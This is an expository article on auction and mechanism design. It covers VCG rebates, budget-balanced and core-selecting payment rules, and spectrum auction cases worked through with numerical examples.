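| Bidders | Most that Bailey's and Cavallo's rebates waste | Most that the best rebates waste |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 6 | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% |

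Rebates designed to limit waste in the worst case can waste more on average than simpler ones. When bidders' values are evenly spread, they waste more on average with four, five or six bidders, but less with eight or more.

No efficient rule that keeps honesty dominant and never runs a deficit can have a better worst case. For three bidders, the proof needs only bids of 0 and 1. Let t₀, t₁ and t₂ be the rebate to a bidder when none, one or both of the others bid 1. If at most one person bids 1, there is no revenue, so the rebates must total zero, which makes t₀ and then t₁ zero. If all three bid 1, the revenue is 1 and each bidder gets t₂, so t₂ can be at most 1/3. If exactly two bid 1, the revenue is again 1, but those two get t₁ = 0 and the third gets t₂, so the rule wastes at least two thirds of the money.

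Moulin reached the same rebates while measuring the waste against the item's value. He objected to using revenue because it can be far smaller than what the participants stand to gain. In the three-heir example, the unreturned 10/3 is 56% of the revenue but 37% of the painting's value.

Rebates work less well outside simple auctions. Guo and Conitzer found that if a second unit can be worth more to a bidder than the first, no rebate rule does better in the worst case than returning nothing, and the same is true of combinatorial auctions in general. Rebates also require a fixed list of participants. With Bailey's rebates, an outsider with no interest in the painting could join the three heirs, bid 0 and collect 1.50.

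### Rebates for public projects

A participant's rebate cannot depend on their own report. In an auction, the revenue depends on a few high bids, so most participants' rebates can be based on those bids. The decision to build a bridge depends on the total of everyone's reports, and no participant's rebate may use the full total. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) shows that the share of welfare lost can still shrink to zero as the group grows.

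In his model, a project costs 1 and each of n people values it at between 0 and 1. If they don't build it, each keeps 1/n of the cost. The payments would balance exactly if each person's hᵢ could use the shortfall, the amount by which total reported value falls below the cost. Since hᵢ can't depend on i's own report, Guo's rule replaces that report with one drawn from the other people's and averages over the possible draws. The resulting estimate has an error, but the error is a known function of total reported value, so the rule can estimate it in the same way and correct for it, then estimate the error in that correction, and so on. After m rounds, the remaining error is at most 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) of the average report, apart from a small extra error because each person's draws leave out their own report. A small extra charge on everyone then rules out a deficit.

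Earlier results guaranteed about half of the possible welfare in large groups, or nearly all of it if reports are assumed to be fractions with limited denominators. Guo's guarantee needs no such assumption, but the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/log log n, where n is the number of people. For a million people log log n is about 2.6, so the theorem is more informative about the limit as n grows than about any real town. The rule also does not ensure voluntary participation.

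### Giving up some efficiency

An organiser who tolerates an occasional wrong outcome can balance the payments exactly. In 2005 the computer scientist Boi Faltings suggested choosing one participant at random, running VCG among the others and giving their payments to the excluded person. The excluded person's report affects nothing and the others face ordinary VCG prices, so honesty remains a dominant strategy whoever is excluded.

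If the draw excludes the first heir, the second gets the painting for 1, and the family's total payoff is 6. Excluding the second or third heir leaves the painting with the first, for a total of 9. The average is 8, compared with 5.67 under Bailey's rebates. With n participants, the group keeps at least (n − 1)/n of the possible welfare on average. For a single item, this is better than the worst-case guarantee of the best rebates with up to five bidders and worse with six or more. Because the exclusion guarantee is an average over draws, a single draw can do much worse. If only one heir wants the painting, there is a 1 in n chance of losing its entire value.

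Another approach is to waste some of the goods. *Destroy to save* (de Clippel, Naroditskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes six roommates who share a car with five seats. VCG gives seats to the five who value the trip most, and each pays the sixth person's value. If all six value the trip at 10, the five passengers pay 50 in total, which is the trip's entire value to them. Rebates cannot help here, because Moulin proved that when all but one of the participants win, no efficient rule can improve on the Vickrey auction's worst case while making honesty a dominant strategy, keeping participation voluntary and avoiding a deficit.

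De Clippel and colleagues' rule fills all five seats when the total payment is low. When the total is high, it leaves one seat empty, fills the other four efficiently and returns most of the money. With n people and n − 1 seats, the group keeps at least 1 − 2/(n² − n) of the possible welfare, which is 93% for the six roommates. Choosing at random who stays home would guarantee them 83% on average. The rule is useless for a single item. But an organiser who chooses between this rule and the best rebates according to the number of goods can guarantee at least 80% of the possible welfare in very large groups, whatever fraction of the participants can get a good.

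Moulin's paper contains two alternatives for the car. The organiser can give one roommate a seat and let that person collect what the others pay for the other four. This balances the payments exactly and keeps at least 80% of the welfare, but it favours one roommate for no reason. If the organiser instead gives up voluntary participation, all five seats can go to the roommates who value them most, with a welfare loss of at most 1/19, about 5%, but the roommate who stays home may have to pay.

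### Dropping the least valuable trade

When both buyers and sellers bid, the imbalance is usually a deficit. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, avoids it by sometimes giving up one trade. Suppose three buyers value a good at 9, 8 and 2, and three sellers with one unit each value theirs at 1, 7 and 8. Two trades are worthwhile, with a total gain of (9 + 8) − (1 + 7) = 9. VCG charges each of the two buyers 7 and pays each of the two sellers 8, which leaves a deficit of 2.

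McAfee's rule starts with a price halfway between the values of the highest-value buyer and the lowest-value seller left out of the worthwhile trades, here (2 + 8)/2 = 5. If everyone in the worthwhile trades accepted that price, they would all trade at 5 and the payments would balance. The seller who values the good at 7 would not accept 5, so the rule cancels the least valuable trade, between the buyer at 8 and the seller at 7, and uses their values as prices. The remaining buyer pays 8 and the remaining seller receives 7, so the organiser keeps 1 instead of running a deficit. The remaining trade creates a gain of 8 out of a possible 9.

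Neither of the dropped traders can gain by lying. The buyer who values the good at 8 would have to bid more than 9 to trade, and would then pay 9. The seller who values it at 7 would have to ask for less than 1, and would then receive 1. The remaining traders cannot change their own price while they stay in the market.

The dropped trade has the smallest gain of the k worthwhile trades, so the rule loses at most 1/k of the total gains. This loss is negligible in a large market, but the rule can lose all the gains when there is only one buyer and one seller.

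The traders do not always receive the gains that remain. Suppose three buyers value the good at 100, 100 and 99, and three sellers at 0, 0 and 120. The trial price is 109.50, which no buyer would pay, so the rule drops one of the two worthwhile trades. The remaining buyer pays 100, the remaining seller receives nothing, and the organiser keeps the entire gain. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that the difference between what buyers pay and what sellers receive can account for almost all the gains from trade, and they present a variant in which the payments balance exactly. Anbarci and Roy (2018), in *Double auctions with no-loss constrained traders*, balance the budget in another way that keeps honesty a dominant strategy. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2017) extended exact balance to traders who buy or sell several units, provided each extra unit is worth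 less to a trader than the last. Their mechanism needs no advance information about values, and its gains approach the maximum as the market grows.

### Honesty as the best reply on average

Payments can sum to zero if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average, if the others are honest. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's expected-externality mechanism, which Kenneth Arrow published separately in 1979, achieves this. It pays each person the total value that the others can expect from the efficient outcome, given that person's report and the known distribution of the others' values. The others split the cost of this payment equally, so no money leaves the group.

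Suppose everyone knows that the three heirs' values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. An heir who reports v receives (1000 − v³)/150, which is the average value of the painting to whichever other heir wins it, counted as zero when the heir who reported v wins. The heirs who report 9, 6 and 1 receive 1.81, 5.23 and 6.66. Each heir also pays half of what each of the other two receives.

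| Heir's report | Receives | Pays toward the others | Net payment received | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.81 | 5.94 | −4.14 | 4.86 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 3.14 |

Apart from rounding, the net payments sum to zero and the payoffs sum to 9. An heir's report affects that heir's payoff only through the heir's own value for the outcome and the payment the heir receives. On average, these two amounts add up to the family's total welfare, which an honest report maximises as long as the other heirs are honest too.

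The guarantee no longer holds when an heir knows more than the general distribution. If the second heir finds out that the first will bid 9, the second heir gains by reporting 0 instead of 6, losing the painting either way but receiving 6.67 instead of 5.23. The payment formula also contains the distribution, so the organiser and all the participants must agree on it. An heir who thinks close rivals are less likely than the formula assumes gains by understating. VCG doesn't require this agreement, because its payments depend only on the reports.

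The mechanism also conflicts with voluntary participation when somebody already owns what is for sale. Suppose one buyer and one seller have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who values the object at 0 never gets it but still has to fund the payment to the seller, so expects to lose 1/3. A seller who values the object at 1 never sells it and expects to gain 1/6. A fixed side payment from the seller to the buyer can shift the loss between them, but these two traders' expected gains always add up to −1/6, so at least one of them expects to lose. This shortfall equals the minimum subsidy for efficient trade. The conflict doesn't arise for heirs with equal claims. In the three-heir example, every heir expects to do better than by drawing lots, whatever their value.

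Voluntary participation matters less inside an organisation. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) describes a planning system for a large retailer. Because the retailer's internal units have to take part, internal planning can combine efficiency, honest reporting and balanced payments. Outside suppliers can refuse, so extending the system to them brings back the conflict between these goals.

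### Keeping bidders unsure which rule will apply

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) keeps the efficient outcome and balances the payments exactly, but it makes an unusual assumption about how people deal with uncertainty. Before bidding, the organiser publishes a menu of payment rules, each of which balances the payments. After bidding, something outside anyone's control, such as a record of an external event, selects one of the rules. The bidders know which rules are possible but not how likely each one is.

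Two rules are enough to balance the payments for the painting. Under rule A, the first heir pays the VCG price and the other two share the revenue. Under rule B, the other two pay their VCG prices and the first heir receives the revenue.

| | VCG | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heir (9) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second heir (6) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Third heir (1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

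The organiser ties each rule to named people before the bids, and the formulas stay the same whoever wins. Neither rule would keep people honest by itself. For example, if the first heir knew that rule B would apply, a very high bid would always win the painting for free. But Odahara assumes that bidders judge the menu by the largest payment they might have to make. Whatever anyone bids, this is the payment under rule A for the first heir and under rule B for the others, and in both cases it equals the VCG payment. Such bidders see the menu as identical to VCG, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. Nobody pays more than under VCG, so participation also remains voluntary.

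The guarantee fails if the bidders know the odds. Every rule on the menu balances the payments, so the expected payments sum to zero for any known probabilities, whereas VCG payments would sum to 6. If a fair coin chooses between A and B, the second heir expects a rebate of 1.50 from an honest bid of 6. A bid of 8 still loses to the first heir's 9, but it raises the revenue to 8 and the expected rebate to 2.

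If bidders know only partly how likely each rule is, the payments can still balance exactly, but they must be larger. In one of Odahara's examples, bidders know that each of three rules will come up at least 4/15 of the time. One rule charges the first heir 14 for a painting worth 9 and pays the other two heirs 7 each. An organiser who runs many such auctions has a related problem, because bidders can learn from experience how often each rule comes up.

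Even when the odds are completely unknown, the scheme depends heavily on the assumption about worst cases. Raising a losing bid from 6 to 8 earns the second heir an extra 1 under rule A and changes nothing under rule B. An heir who is confident of losing and thinks rule A is at all possible will therefore overbid. Odahara accepts this and recommends ordinary rebates wherever the organiser is allowed to keep some of the money. His scheme is for organisations whose charter or accounting rules forbid them to keep any.

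### Computing the best balanced rule

Each of these mechanisms comes from a clever idea about a particular setting. An organiser might prefer to list the possible values and outcomes and have a computer search for the best rule. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a fast algorithm exists for this search, a question he wrote for a 2015 programme at the Simons Institute.

Conitzer asks whether an algorithm can always find, in polynomial time, a rule that maximizes expected welfare while using no lotteries, making honesty a dominant strategy, leaving nobody worse off and balancing the payments exactly. The number of participants is fixed, perhaps at two. Each has a finite list of possible types with known probabilities, and the list of outcomes is also finite. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of these lists.

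If the rule can use lotteries over outcomes, linear programming finds the best rule in polynomial time, because the probabilities and payments only have to satisfy linear inequalities. Without lotteries, the rule must pick one outcome for every combination of types. Two people with ten types each and two possible outcomes already allow 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. Choosing the assignment is the hard part, since finding payments for a fixed assignment is again a linear problem.

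Exact balance, where money can move among the participants but cannot leave the group, falls between two problems with known answers. If a seller can keep the payments, VCG solves the problem. If the organiser may not use payments, finding the best rule without lotteries is NP-hard even when only one person reports a type. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of other problems that researchers believe are intractable.

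## When the seller earns little or nothing

A seller who is not among the bidders can keep whatever they pay, so the payments no longer have to sum to zero. The seller cares about revenue, but under VCG valuable goods can sell for nothing even when several bidders compete for them.

### Two licences and no revenue

Ausubel and Milgrom illustrate this with a sale of two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and value it at $2 billion. The efficient outcome gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion.

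Without bidder 3, the other two bidders could have had a total value of at most 2, whether bidder 1 got the pair or bidder 2 got a licence. In the chosen outcome their total value is also 2, all of it bidder 2's. Bidder 3 therefore pays 2 − 2 = 0, and by the same calculation so does bidder 2. The seller earns nothing from a pair of licences that bidder 1 would have bought for 2.

Removing one of the small bidders frees a single licence, which is useless to bidder 1. Removing both would free the pair, but VCG calculates each winner's payment separately, so it doesn't charge for the loss that two winners jointly impose on another bidder.

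More competition can lower the seller's revenue. Without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 would tie at 2, and whichever of them won would pay 2. Adding bidder 3 cuts the revenue to zero. Higher bids can also lower revenue. In the table, bidder 1 still values the pair at 2, while bidders 2 and 3 value a single licence equally.

| Value of one licence to bidders 2 and 3 | Winner | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bidder 1 | 1.0 |
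| 0.9 | Bidder 1 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 0 |

While bidder 1 wins, the price is the sum of the losing bids, so it rises when they do. Once the small bidders win, each pays only the part of bidder 1's bid of 2 that the other small bidder's bid does not cover, so a higher bid from one lowers the other's price. Losing bidders can exploit this to win goods cheaply, as can a single bidder using several names.

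The rule also distorts decisions that firms make before the auction. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 could merge, which would raise the value of the two licences from 4 to 4 + X. If they stay apart, they pay nothing and gain 4 between them. If they merge, they face only bidder 1, pay 2 for the pair and gain 2 + X. They profit from merging only if X is more than 2, so VCG discourages mergers that would create less value than that. Honest bidding makes the outcome efficient for a given set of bidders, but it doesn't ensure that firms merge when doing so would create value.

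If bidder 1 values each licence at 1 on its own instead of wanting only the pair, bidders 2 and 3 pay 1 each and the seller collects 2. A merged firm would also pay 2, so any positive X makes the merger worthwhile.

### The core

Economists judge whether revenue is too low by asking whether the seller and some of the bidders could do better through a side deal. Let w(S) be the highest total value that the seller and a set S of bidders could create by trading among themselves. A group without the seller has nothing to trade, so it creates zero. A division of the gains, with the revenue as the seller's share, is in the core if it distributes all the available value and gives every group at least as much in total as it could create alone.

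The licence outcome is not in the core, because the seller and bidder 1 could create a value of 2 by themselves, while VCG leaves both with nothing. If bidder 1 bought both licences for 1, each would gain 1. To rule out all such deals, bidders 2 and 3 must together pay at least 2, split in any way that has neither paying more than 2.

A government that has published its auction rules will not usually abandon them for a side deal, so the core is more useful as a standard for prices than as a prediction of what sellers will do. Ausubel and Milgrom defend it as such a standard. They imagine brokers who compete to hire the seller and the bidders, pay each of them a wage and keep the value the group creates. The payoffs in the core are exactly the wages at which no broker loses money and none can find a profitable group to hire.

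The same conflict appears in video advertising, where a commercial break holds several ads. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) examines what to tell advertisers who pay what they bid and want to know how little they could have bid and still won. Telling them their VCG payments can mislead them, though it seems like a natural answer. In an auction like the one for the licences, each small bidder would learn that a bid of zero was enough, and if both then bid zero, the bidder who wants everything would win.

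### When the VCG outcome is in the core

When bidders bid honestly, each bidder's VCG payoff is the most that bidder can get anywhere in the core. This payoff, written mᵢ for bidder i, is the amount the bidder's presence adds to the total value. If bidder i got more than mᵢ, everyone else would be left with less than they could create without i, so they would do better to leave i out. This maximum is attainable because the core always contains a division that gives mᵢ to bidder i, nothing to the other bidders and the rest to the seller.

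VCG gives each bidder their highest core payoff, but there may be no core outcome that does this for all bidders at once. In the licence auction, either bidder 2 or bidder 3 can get a payoff of 2 in the core, but their combined payoff can't exceed 2. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the VCG outcome is in the core, every bidder prefers it to any other core outcome and the seller gets the lowest core revenue. If it is outside the core, the seller gets strictly less than in every core outcome. *Core-competitive Auctions* (2015) points out that VCG revenue can be arbitrarily lower than the lowest core revenue in this case.

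Sushil Bikhchandani and Joseph Ostroy found the exact test in 2002. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, states it as a condition on how much value disappears when buyers leave. Buyers are substitutes if, for every group T of buyers,

w(all) − w(all except T) ≥ the sum of mᵢ over the members of T.

The VCG outcome is in the core if and only if, for every group T of buyers, removing the whole group lowers total value by at least as much as the sum of the losses from removing its members one at a time. VCG leaves the seller and the buyers outside T with w(all) minus the payoffs of T's members. They can do better alone exactly when that amount is less than w(all except T), which is when the condition fails for T. In the licence auction, the condition fails because removing bidders 2 and 3 together lowers total value by 4 − 2 = 2, while removing each one separately lowers it by 2,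 for a sum of 4.

A seller cannot run this test before the auction because it requires every bidder's values. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the VCG outcome is in the core for every possible set of participants exactly when an additional bidder never adds more value to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller group within it, a property called bidder-submodularity.

That condition applies to the bidders as a group. The corresponding condition on each bidder is gross substitutes, which means that raising the price of one item never lowers the bidder's demand for another. If every bidder's values satisfy it, the VCG outcome is in the core no matter which of them take part. Bidder 1 violates it. At a price of 0.9 per licence, bidder 1 wants both, but if one price rises to 1.2, the pair costs 2.1 and bidder 1 wants neither.

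In the proof, a newcomer who takes some goods leaves fewer for the other bidders, which affects them in the same way as a higher price for the missing goods. If the goods are substitutes, the others then value the remaining goods more. The next newcomer therefore takes goods that are worth more to the others, and adds less to the total value.

Gross substitutes is also close to necessary for keeping the VCG outcome in the core. Suppose there is one unit of each item, there are at least four potential bidders, and bidders can have any additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items. If a bidder can also have even one set of values that violates gross substitutes, then some combination of the bidders' values puts the VCG outcome outside the core. Under the same assumptions, but with three or more potential bidders, an extra bidder is guaranteed never to lower the seller's revenue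 if and only if all possible values satisfy gross substitutes.

By the same theorems, the gross substitutes condition removes the bias against mergers. Ausubel and Milgrom's conclusion lists discouraged mergers among the faults that remain when goods are substitutes, but this contradicts their results. When buyers are substitutes, two of them together add at least the sum of their separate contributions, so they never lose by merging. They may profit even if the merger creates no value. For example, if three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 3, the first two can cut the price from 8 to 3 by merging.

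### How often the outcome falls short

The necessity theorem shows that bad combinations of values exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. For a rough idea in the licence auction, suppose the values are independent, bidder 1's value for the pair is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each small bidder's value for a licence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The small bidders win half the time, and whenever they do, the VCG outcome is outside the core. In one auction in six, the seller earns nothing. Revenue averages 0.58, compared with 0.71 at the lowest core prices for the same values. The seller's average loss is therefore about 18% of the core revenue, much less than the original example suggests.

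*Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* (Rostek and Yoder, 2025) studies auctions in which bidders can sell goods they already own, such as spectrum or water rights, as well as buy. It shows that in these auctions the gross substitutes condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for the VCG outcome to be in the core.

VCG can leave the seller with low revenue even when only one kind of good is sold. Suppose an auctioneer has one unit to sell, and the owner of a second unit, who has no use for it, also takes part. Three buyers value a unit at 10, 10 and 8. The two highest-value buyers win and pay 8 each. The owner receives 10, because the second unit adds 10 to the total value, and the auctioneer keeps the remaining 6. The auctioneer and one of the winners, who gains 2, together have 8 but could create 10 by trading with each other. If the auctioneer had barred the owner, the two highest-value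 buyers would have competed for a single unit and the price would have been 10.

Rostek and Yoder find that whether the VCG outcome is in the core in these auctions depends on how much the bidders differ. If their tastes and starting holdings differ greatly, most of the gains come from trades among the bidders, and the outcome is outside the core. If the bidders are fairly similar and most of the gains come from the new goods on offer, the outcome can be in the core even when some bidders regard the goods as complements.

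### Sales that brought in almost nothing

The seller can earn little or nothing even when the outcome is in the core. In Maniyar's example, two buyers each want one of three identical licences, which one buyer values at 10 and the other at 8. Both pay nothing, since neither deprives the other of anything. No side deal would improve on this, because nobody else wants a licence.

New Zealand's government faced weak competition in 1990, when it sold spectrum licences in separate second-price auctions. According to the economist John McMillan's 1994 account, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid the next-highest bid of NZ$6. Another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Both prices were consistent with the core because each licence had only one strong bidder. The separate auctions were also cruder than VCG, because a firm that wanted any one of several similar licences could not express this in its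 bids and had to guess which licence to bid on.

These gaps embarrassed the government because the public could see them. Ausubel and Milgrom note that outrage over winners who pay far less than their announced maximum can lead to cancelled sales or renegotiated terms. But the gap overstates the government's loss, because the firm that offered NZ$7 million would have bid less, perhaps much less, in an auction where winners pay what they bid.

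A case in the United States resembles the two-licence example. In 2016–17 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, ran an auction to move spectrum from television broadcasters to mobile carriers. The main stages determined how many blocks of spectrum each carrier won in each area. An assignment stage then determined which blocks each carrier got and priced them with VCG. Maniyar reports the result for the area covering DeKalb, Illinois and Kenosha, Wisconsin.

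| Bidder | Blocks received | Bid for those blocks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | B, C, D | US$3,500,000 | 0 |
| U.S. Cellular | E, F, G | US$8,700,000 | 0 |
| Dish Network | A | 0 | 0 |

U.S. Cellular received block G for free, even though it displaced Dish, which had bid about US$237,000 for the block. The auction gave each carrier adjacent blocks, and T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular were each entitled to three. Dish could therefore get block G only if both of them moved, one to blocks A–C and the other to D–F. When the FCC priced one carrier's assignment, it disregarded that carrier's bids but not its right to three blocks. The other carrier's preference for its own position was then enough to keep Dish out. The FCC could have given block G to Dish only by disregarding both carriers' bids, just as bidder 1 in the licence auction could win only if both small bidders were absent.

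Lawrence Ausubel and Oleg Baranov analysed the assignment stage in the *Journal of Economic Theory* (2026) and found three areas in which the government earned nothing. Low payments were also common in other areas. Bidders who prefer particular positions in a band can easily end up paying little or nothing, even when every carrier already has a right to its number of blocks.

### Whether low revenue rules VCG out

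Ausubel and Milgrom call the revenue problem "decisive" for most practical applications. That is hard to dispute for a private seller of complementary goods, who cares mainly about money. Package bidding is most useful when goods are complements, but that is also when VCG is no longer guaranteed to produce a core outcome.

Their own result on expected payments qualifies the claim. In the calculation above, every efficient auction that neither charges nor pays losers earns the same 0.58 on average as VCG. The 0.71 from core prices assumes that bidders still report honestly, but they have reason not to if those prices are higher than VCG's. Maniyar proves that when values can vary freely, an efficient auction must charge VCG payments if honesty is always a dominant strategy and the outcome is always in the core. Raising more revenue therefore requires giving up honesty or efficiency.

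A government might reasonably put efficiency first. Ausubel and Milgrom observe that it could sell the two licences as an indivisible pair, and three bidders each willing to pay 2 would then push the price to 2. But if the winner cannot resell, the licences create a value of only 2 instead of 4. If raising 1 in tax destroys 0.20 of value elsewhere, the extra revenue of 2 avoids a loss of 0.40, while selling the licences as a pair loses 2 of value. In this case, giving them away is better for the public, but the politicians who have to explain the result may disagree. Revenue is one of the measures that the public and politicians emphasise most, even in auctions with other official goals.

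Ausubel and Peter Cramton argued in 1999 that a seller is right to consider only efficiency in the extreme case where a resale market follows the auction and realises every remaining gain from trade. Real resale markets leave some of those gains unrealised, as one would expect from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

Reserve prices are a simpler remedy. The seller sets a minimum price per item before seeing the bids, and honesty remains a dominant strategy because no bidder can influence the minimum. With a reserve of 0.5 per licence, bidders 2 and 3 would pay 0.5 each and the seller would collect 1. That is still less than the 2 bidder 1 would be willing to pay, so the outcome remains outside the core. A reserve of 1 would be enough, but only because bidder 1's value is 2, which the seller does not know in advance. If the small bidders had valued a licence at 0.9 and bidder 1 had valued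 the pair at 1.8, the same reserve would have left both licences unsold.

A reserve price helps more when the problem is a single strong bidder. In New Zealand, a minimum of NZ$1 million would have raised the price of the NZ$5,000 licence to that amount, if the firm's bid reflected its value. To set such a minimum, though, the seller needs some idea of what a licence is worth. Attracting more bidders would also help, but an efficient auction can discourage them. Jeremy Bulow, Ming Huang and Paul Klemperer described in 1999 how bidders who are unlikely to win may not enter a second-price auction, which leaves the favourite with little competition.

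In some markets VCG costs the seller little or no revenue. When a search engine sells advertising positions beside its results and each advertiser can take only one, the positions are substitutes, so the VCG outcome is in the core. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) compares VCG with the generalised second-price rule, which charges each advertiser according to the next-highest bid. In theory the two rules should raise about the same revenue, because advertisers adjust their bids to the rule.

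The stakes in the FCC's assignment stage were also small. The winners in the DeKalb and Kenosha area bid a total of US$12.2 million for their preferred blocks, in an auction that raised about US$19.8 billion. To rule out a side deal with Dish, they would have had to pay a total of about US$237,000, 2% of what they bid. The FCC chose VCG for this stage to limit how much revenue would move out of the main stages. Carriers that expect to pay a lot for particular blocks have reason to bid less in the main stages, which settle how many blocks each will get. According to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025), a review of the auction's design suggested that core prices could have avoided some of the zero payments but would have created practical difficulties in other stages.

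## Charging core prices instead

When VCG prices are too low to be in the core, an auctioneer can keep the allocation and raise the prices. Day and Milgrom (2008) analysed these auctions in *Core-selecting package auctions*. The auctioneer accepts bids on packages and picks the allocation with the highest total bid, as under VCG. The auctioneer then sets prices that put the outcome in the core, treating the bids as the bidders' true values. This means no group of losing bidders can use the bids to argue that the seller turned down a better deal.

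### Which core prices to charge

A VCG payment equals the loss that one winner causes the others. Under core pricing, every group of winners must together pay at least the loss the group causes everyone else. In the licence auction, bidder 1 bids 2 for the pair, and bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 for a single licence. VCG charges bidders 2 and 3 nothing, but their core prices must total at least 2.

Many pairs of prices meet this condition. Auctioneers usually find the lowest total among core prices, then choose the core prices with that total that are closest to the VCG payments, measured by the sum of squared differences. In the licence auction the lowest total is 2, and the closest prices to (0, 0) are (1, 1). If the VCG payments are already in the core, they don't change. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe how to compute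 such prices and report on their use in European spectrum auctions.

Core prices must satisfy a condition for each group of winners, and the number of groups doubles with every extra winner, so the computation adds conditions only as it needs them. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* adapts an example from Day and Cramton. Three bidders win items A, B and C with bids of 20 each. The losing bids are 28 for A and B, 26 for A and C, 23 for B and C, 41 for all three, and 10 for each single item. The VCG payments are 10 each, or 30 in total, so the bidder who offered 41 has the strongest complaint. Raising each price to 13.67 removes that complaint, but the winners of A and B then pay 27.33 together, less than the losing bid of 28 for that pair. Requiring them to pay at least 28 gives prices of 14, 14 and 13, and no complaints remain.

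*Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010) compares several other ways to divide the total payment between the winners. In its example, two small bidders bid 6 and 8 for one licence each and beat a bid of 10 for the pair.

| Payment rule | Bidder who bid 6 pays | Bidder who bid 8 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Nearest to VCG | 4 | 6 | 10 |
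| Proxy rule | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| In proportion to the bids | 4.29 | 5.71 | 10 |
| Each winner's own bid | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The proxy rule imitates an ascending auction. Software agents raise the bids in tiny steps until the bidder for the pair drops out at 10, with each small bidder at 5. A small bidder with a limit below 5 would pay that limit, and the other would pay the rest of the 10.

### What a bidder gains by bidding low

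Unlike VCG prices, core prices above the VCG level depend on the winner's own bid. Suppose bidder 2 in the licence auction bids 1 instead of 2. Bidder 2's VCG payment is still 0, but bidder 3's rises to 1, because bidder 2's bid covers only half of bidder 1's. The two payments fall 1 short of the required total of 2, and the nearest-VCG rule splits the missing 1 equally, so bidder 2 pays 0.5 and bidder 3 pays 1.5. Both still win and the seller still collects 2, but bidder 2 pays half as much as before and bidder 3 pays the difference.

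Bidder 3 has the same incentive. If both bid 0.9, their total of 1.8 is less than bidder 1's bid of 2, so bidder 1 wins the pair for 1.8 and welfare drops from 4 to 2.

By misreporting, a winner can gain at most the difference between its core price and its VCG price, which is 1 for each small bidder here. Added up over all the winners, these possible gains equal the extra revenue that core prices bring in. *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (Milgrom and Day, 2006) shows that, among core-selecting auctions, the incentives to misreport are smallest in those that always choose a bidder-optimal point, meaning that no other point in the core is better for one bidder without being worse for another. Core prices with the lowest total are always bidder-optimal, which is why auctioneers choose them.

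Day and Milgrom also argued that when an auction charges the core prices that give the seller the least revenue, higher bids never reduce that revenue, whereas under VCG they can. Lamy (2010), in a comment also titled *Core-selecting package auctions*, showed that this holds with two goods but not always with three or more.

Even when a payment rule limits how much bidders can gain by lying, Erdil and Klemperer point out in *A New Payment Rule for Core Selecting Package Auctions* that bidders can often find small, almost riskless lies that are profitable. Under the nearest-VCG rule, bidder 2 can cut its bid from 2 to 1.98 and save 0.01, with hardly any chance of losing the licence. Erdil and Klemperer propose reference rules, which measure closeness from some point other than the VCG payments. If that point is zero, bidder 2 pays 1 whether it bids 2, 1.98 or 1. It has to bid below 1 to pay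 less, though large lies remain as profitable as before.

Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015) found that the nearest-VCG rule gives bidders large incentives to misreport and divides the gains unfairly, in favour of larger bidders. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2022) reports a computer search that estimated how bidders would behave under 366 core-selecting rules in 31 settings. Some of these rules did better than the nearest-VCG rule on efficiency, incentives and revenue.

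### The Goeree–Lien theorem

If bidders shade their bids, meaning that they bid less than their values, prices in the core as measured by the bids may be outside the core as measured by the values. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, ask whether any auction at all, whatever its bidding format and payment rule, can reach the core of the true values once bidders act in their own interest. They assume the following:

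- Each bidder's private information is independent of the others', and a bidder might turn out to value everything at zero.
- Values vary regularly enough with that information for the outcome rule to fix expected payoffs up to a constant, as in Krishna and Perry's argument.
- Utility is quasilinear.
- Each bidder's strategy is the best reply on average to the others' strategies. Honesty need not be a dominant strategy, and the bids need not be honest at all.
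- The outcome is in the core for every combination of true values.

Under these assumptions, a core-selecting auction must give the seller and every bidder the same payoffs as VCG, whatever the bidders' values. Such an auction therefore exists only where the VCG outcome is always in the core.

The proof starts from the fact that core outcomes are efficient, so the goods go to the same bidders as under VCG. Each bidder's average payoff can therefore differ from its VCG average only by a constant, and that constant is zero because a bidder who values everything at zero has a payoff of zero in either auction. A bidder's payoff in the core also never exceeds its VCG payoff, so the averages can be equal only if the payoffs themselves are equal in practically every case.

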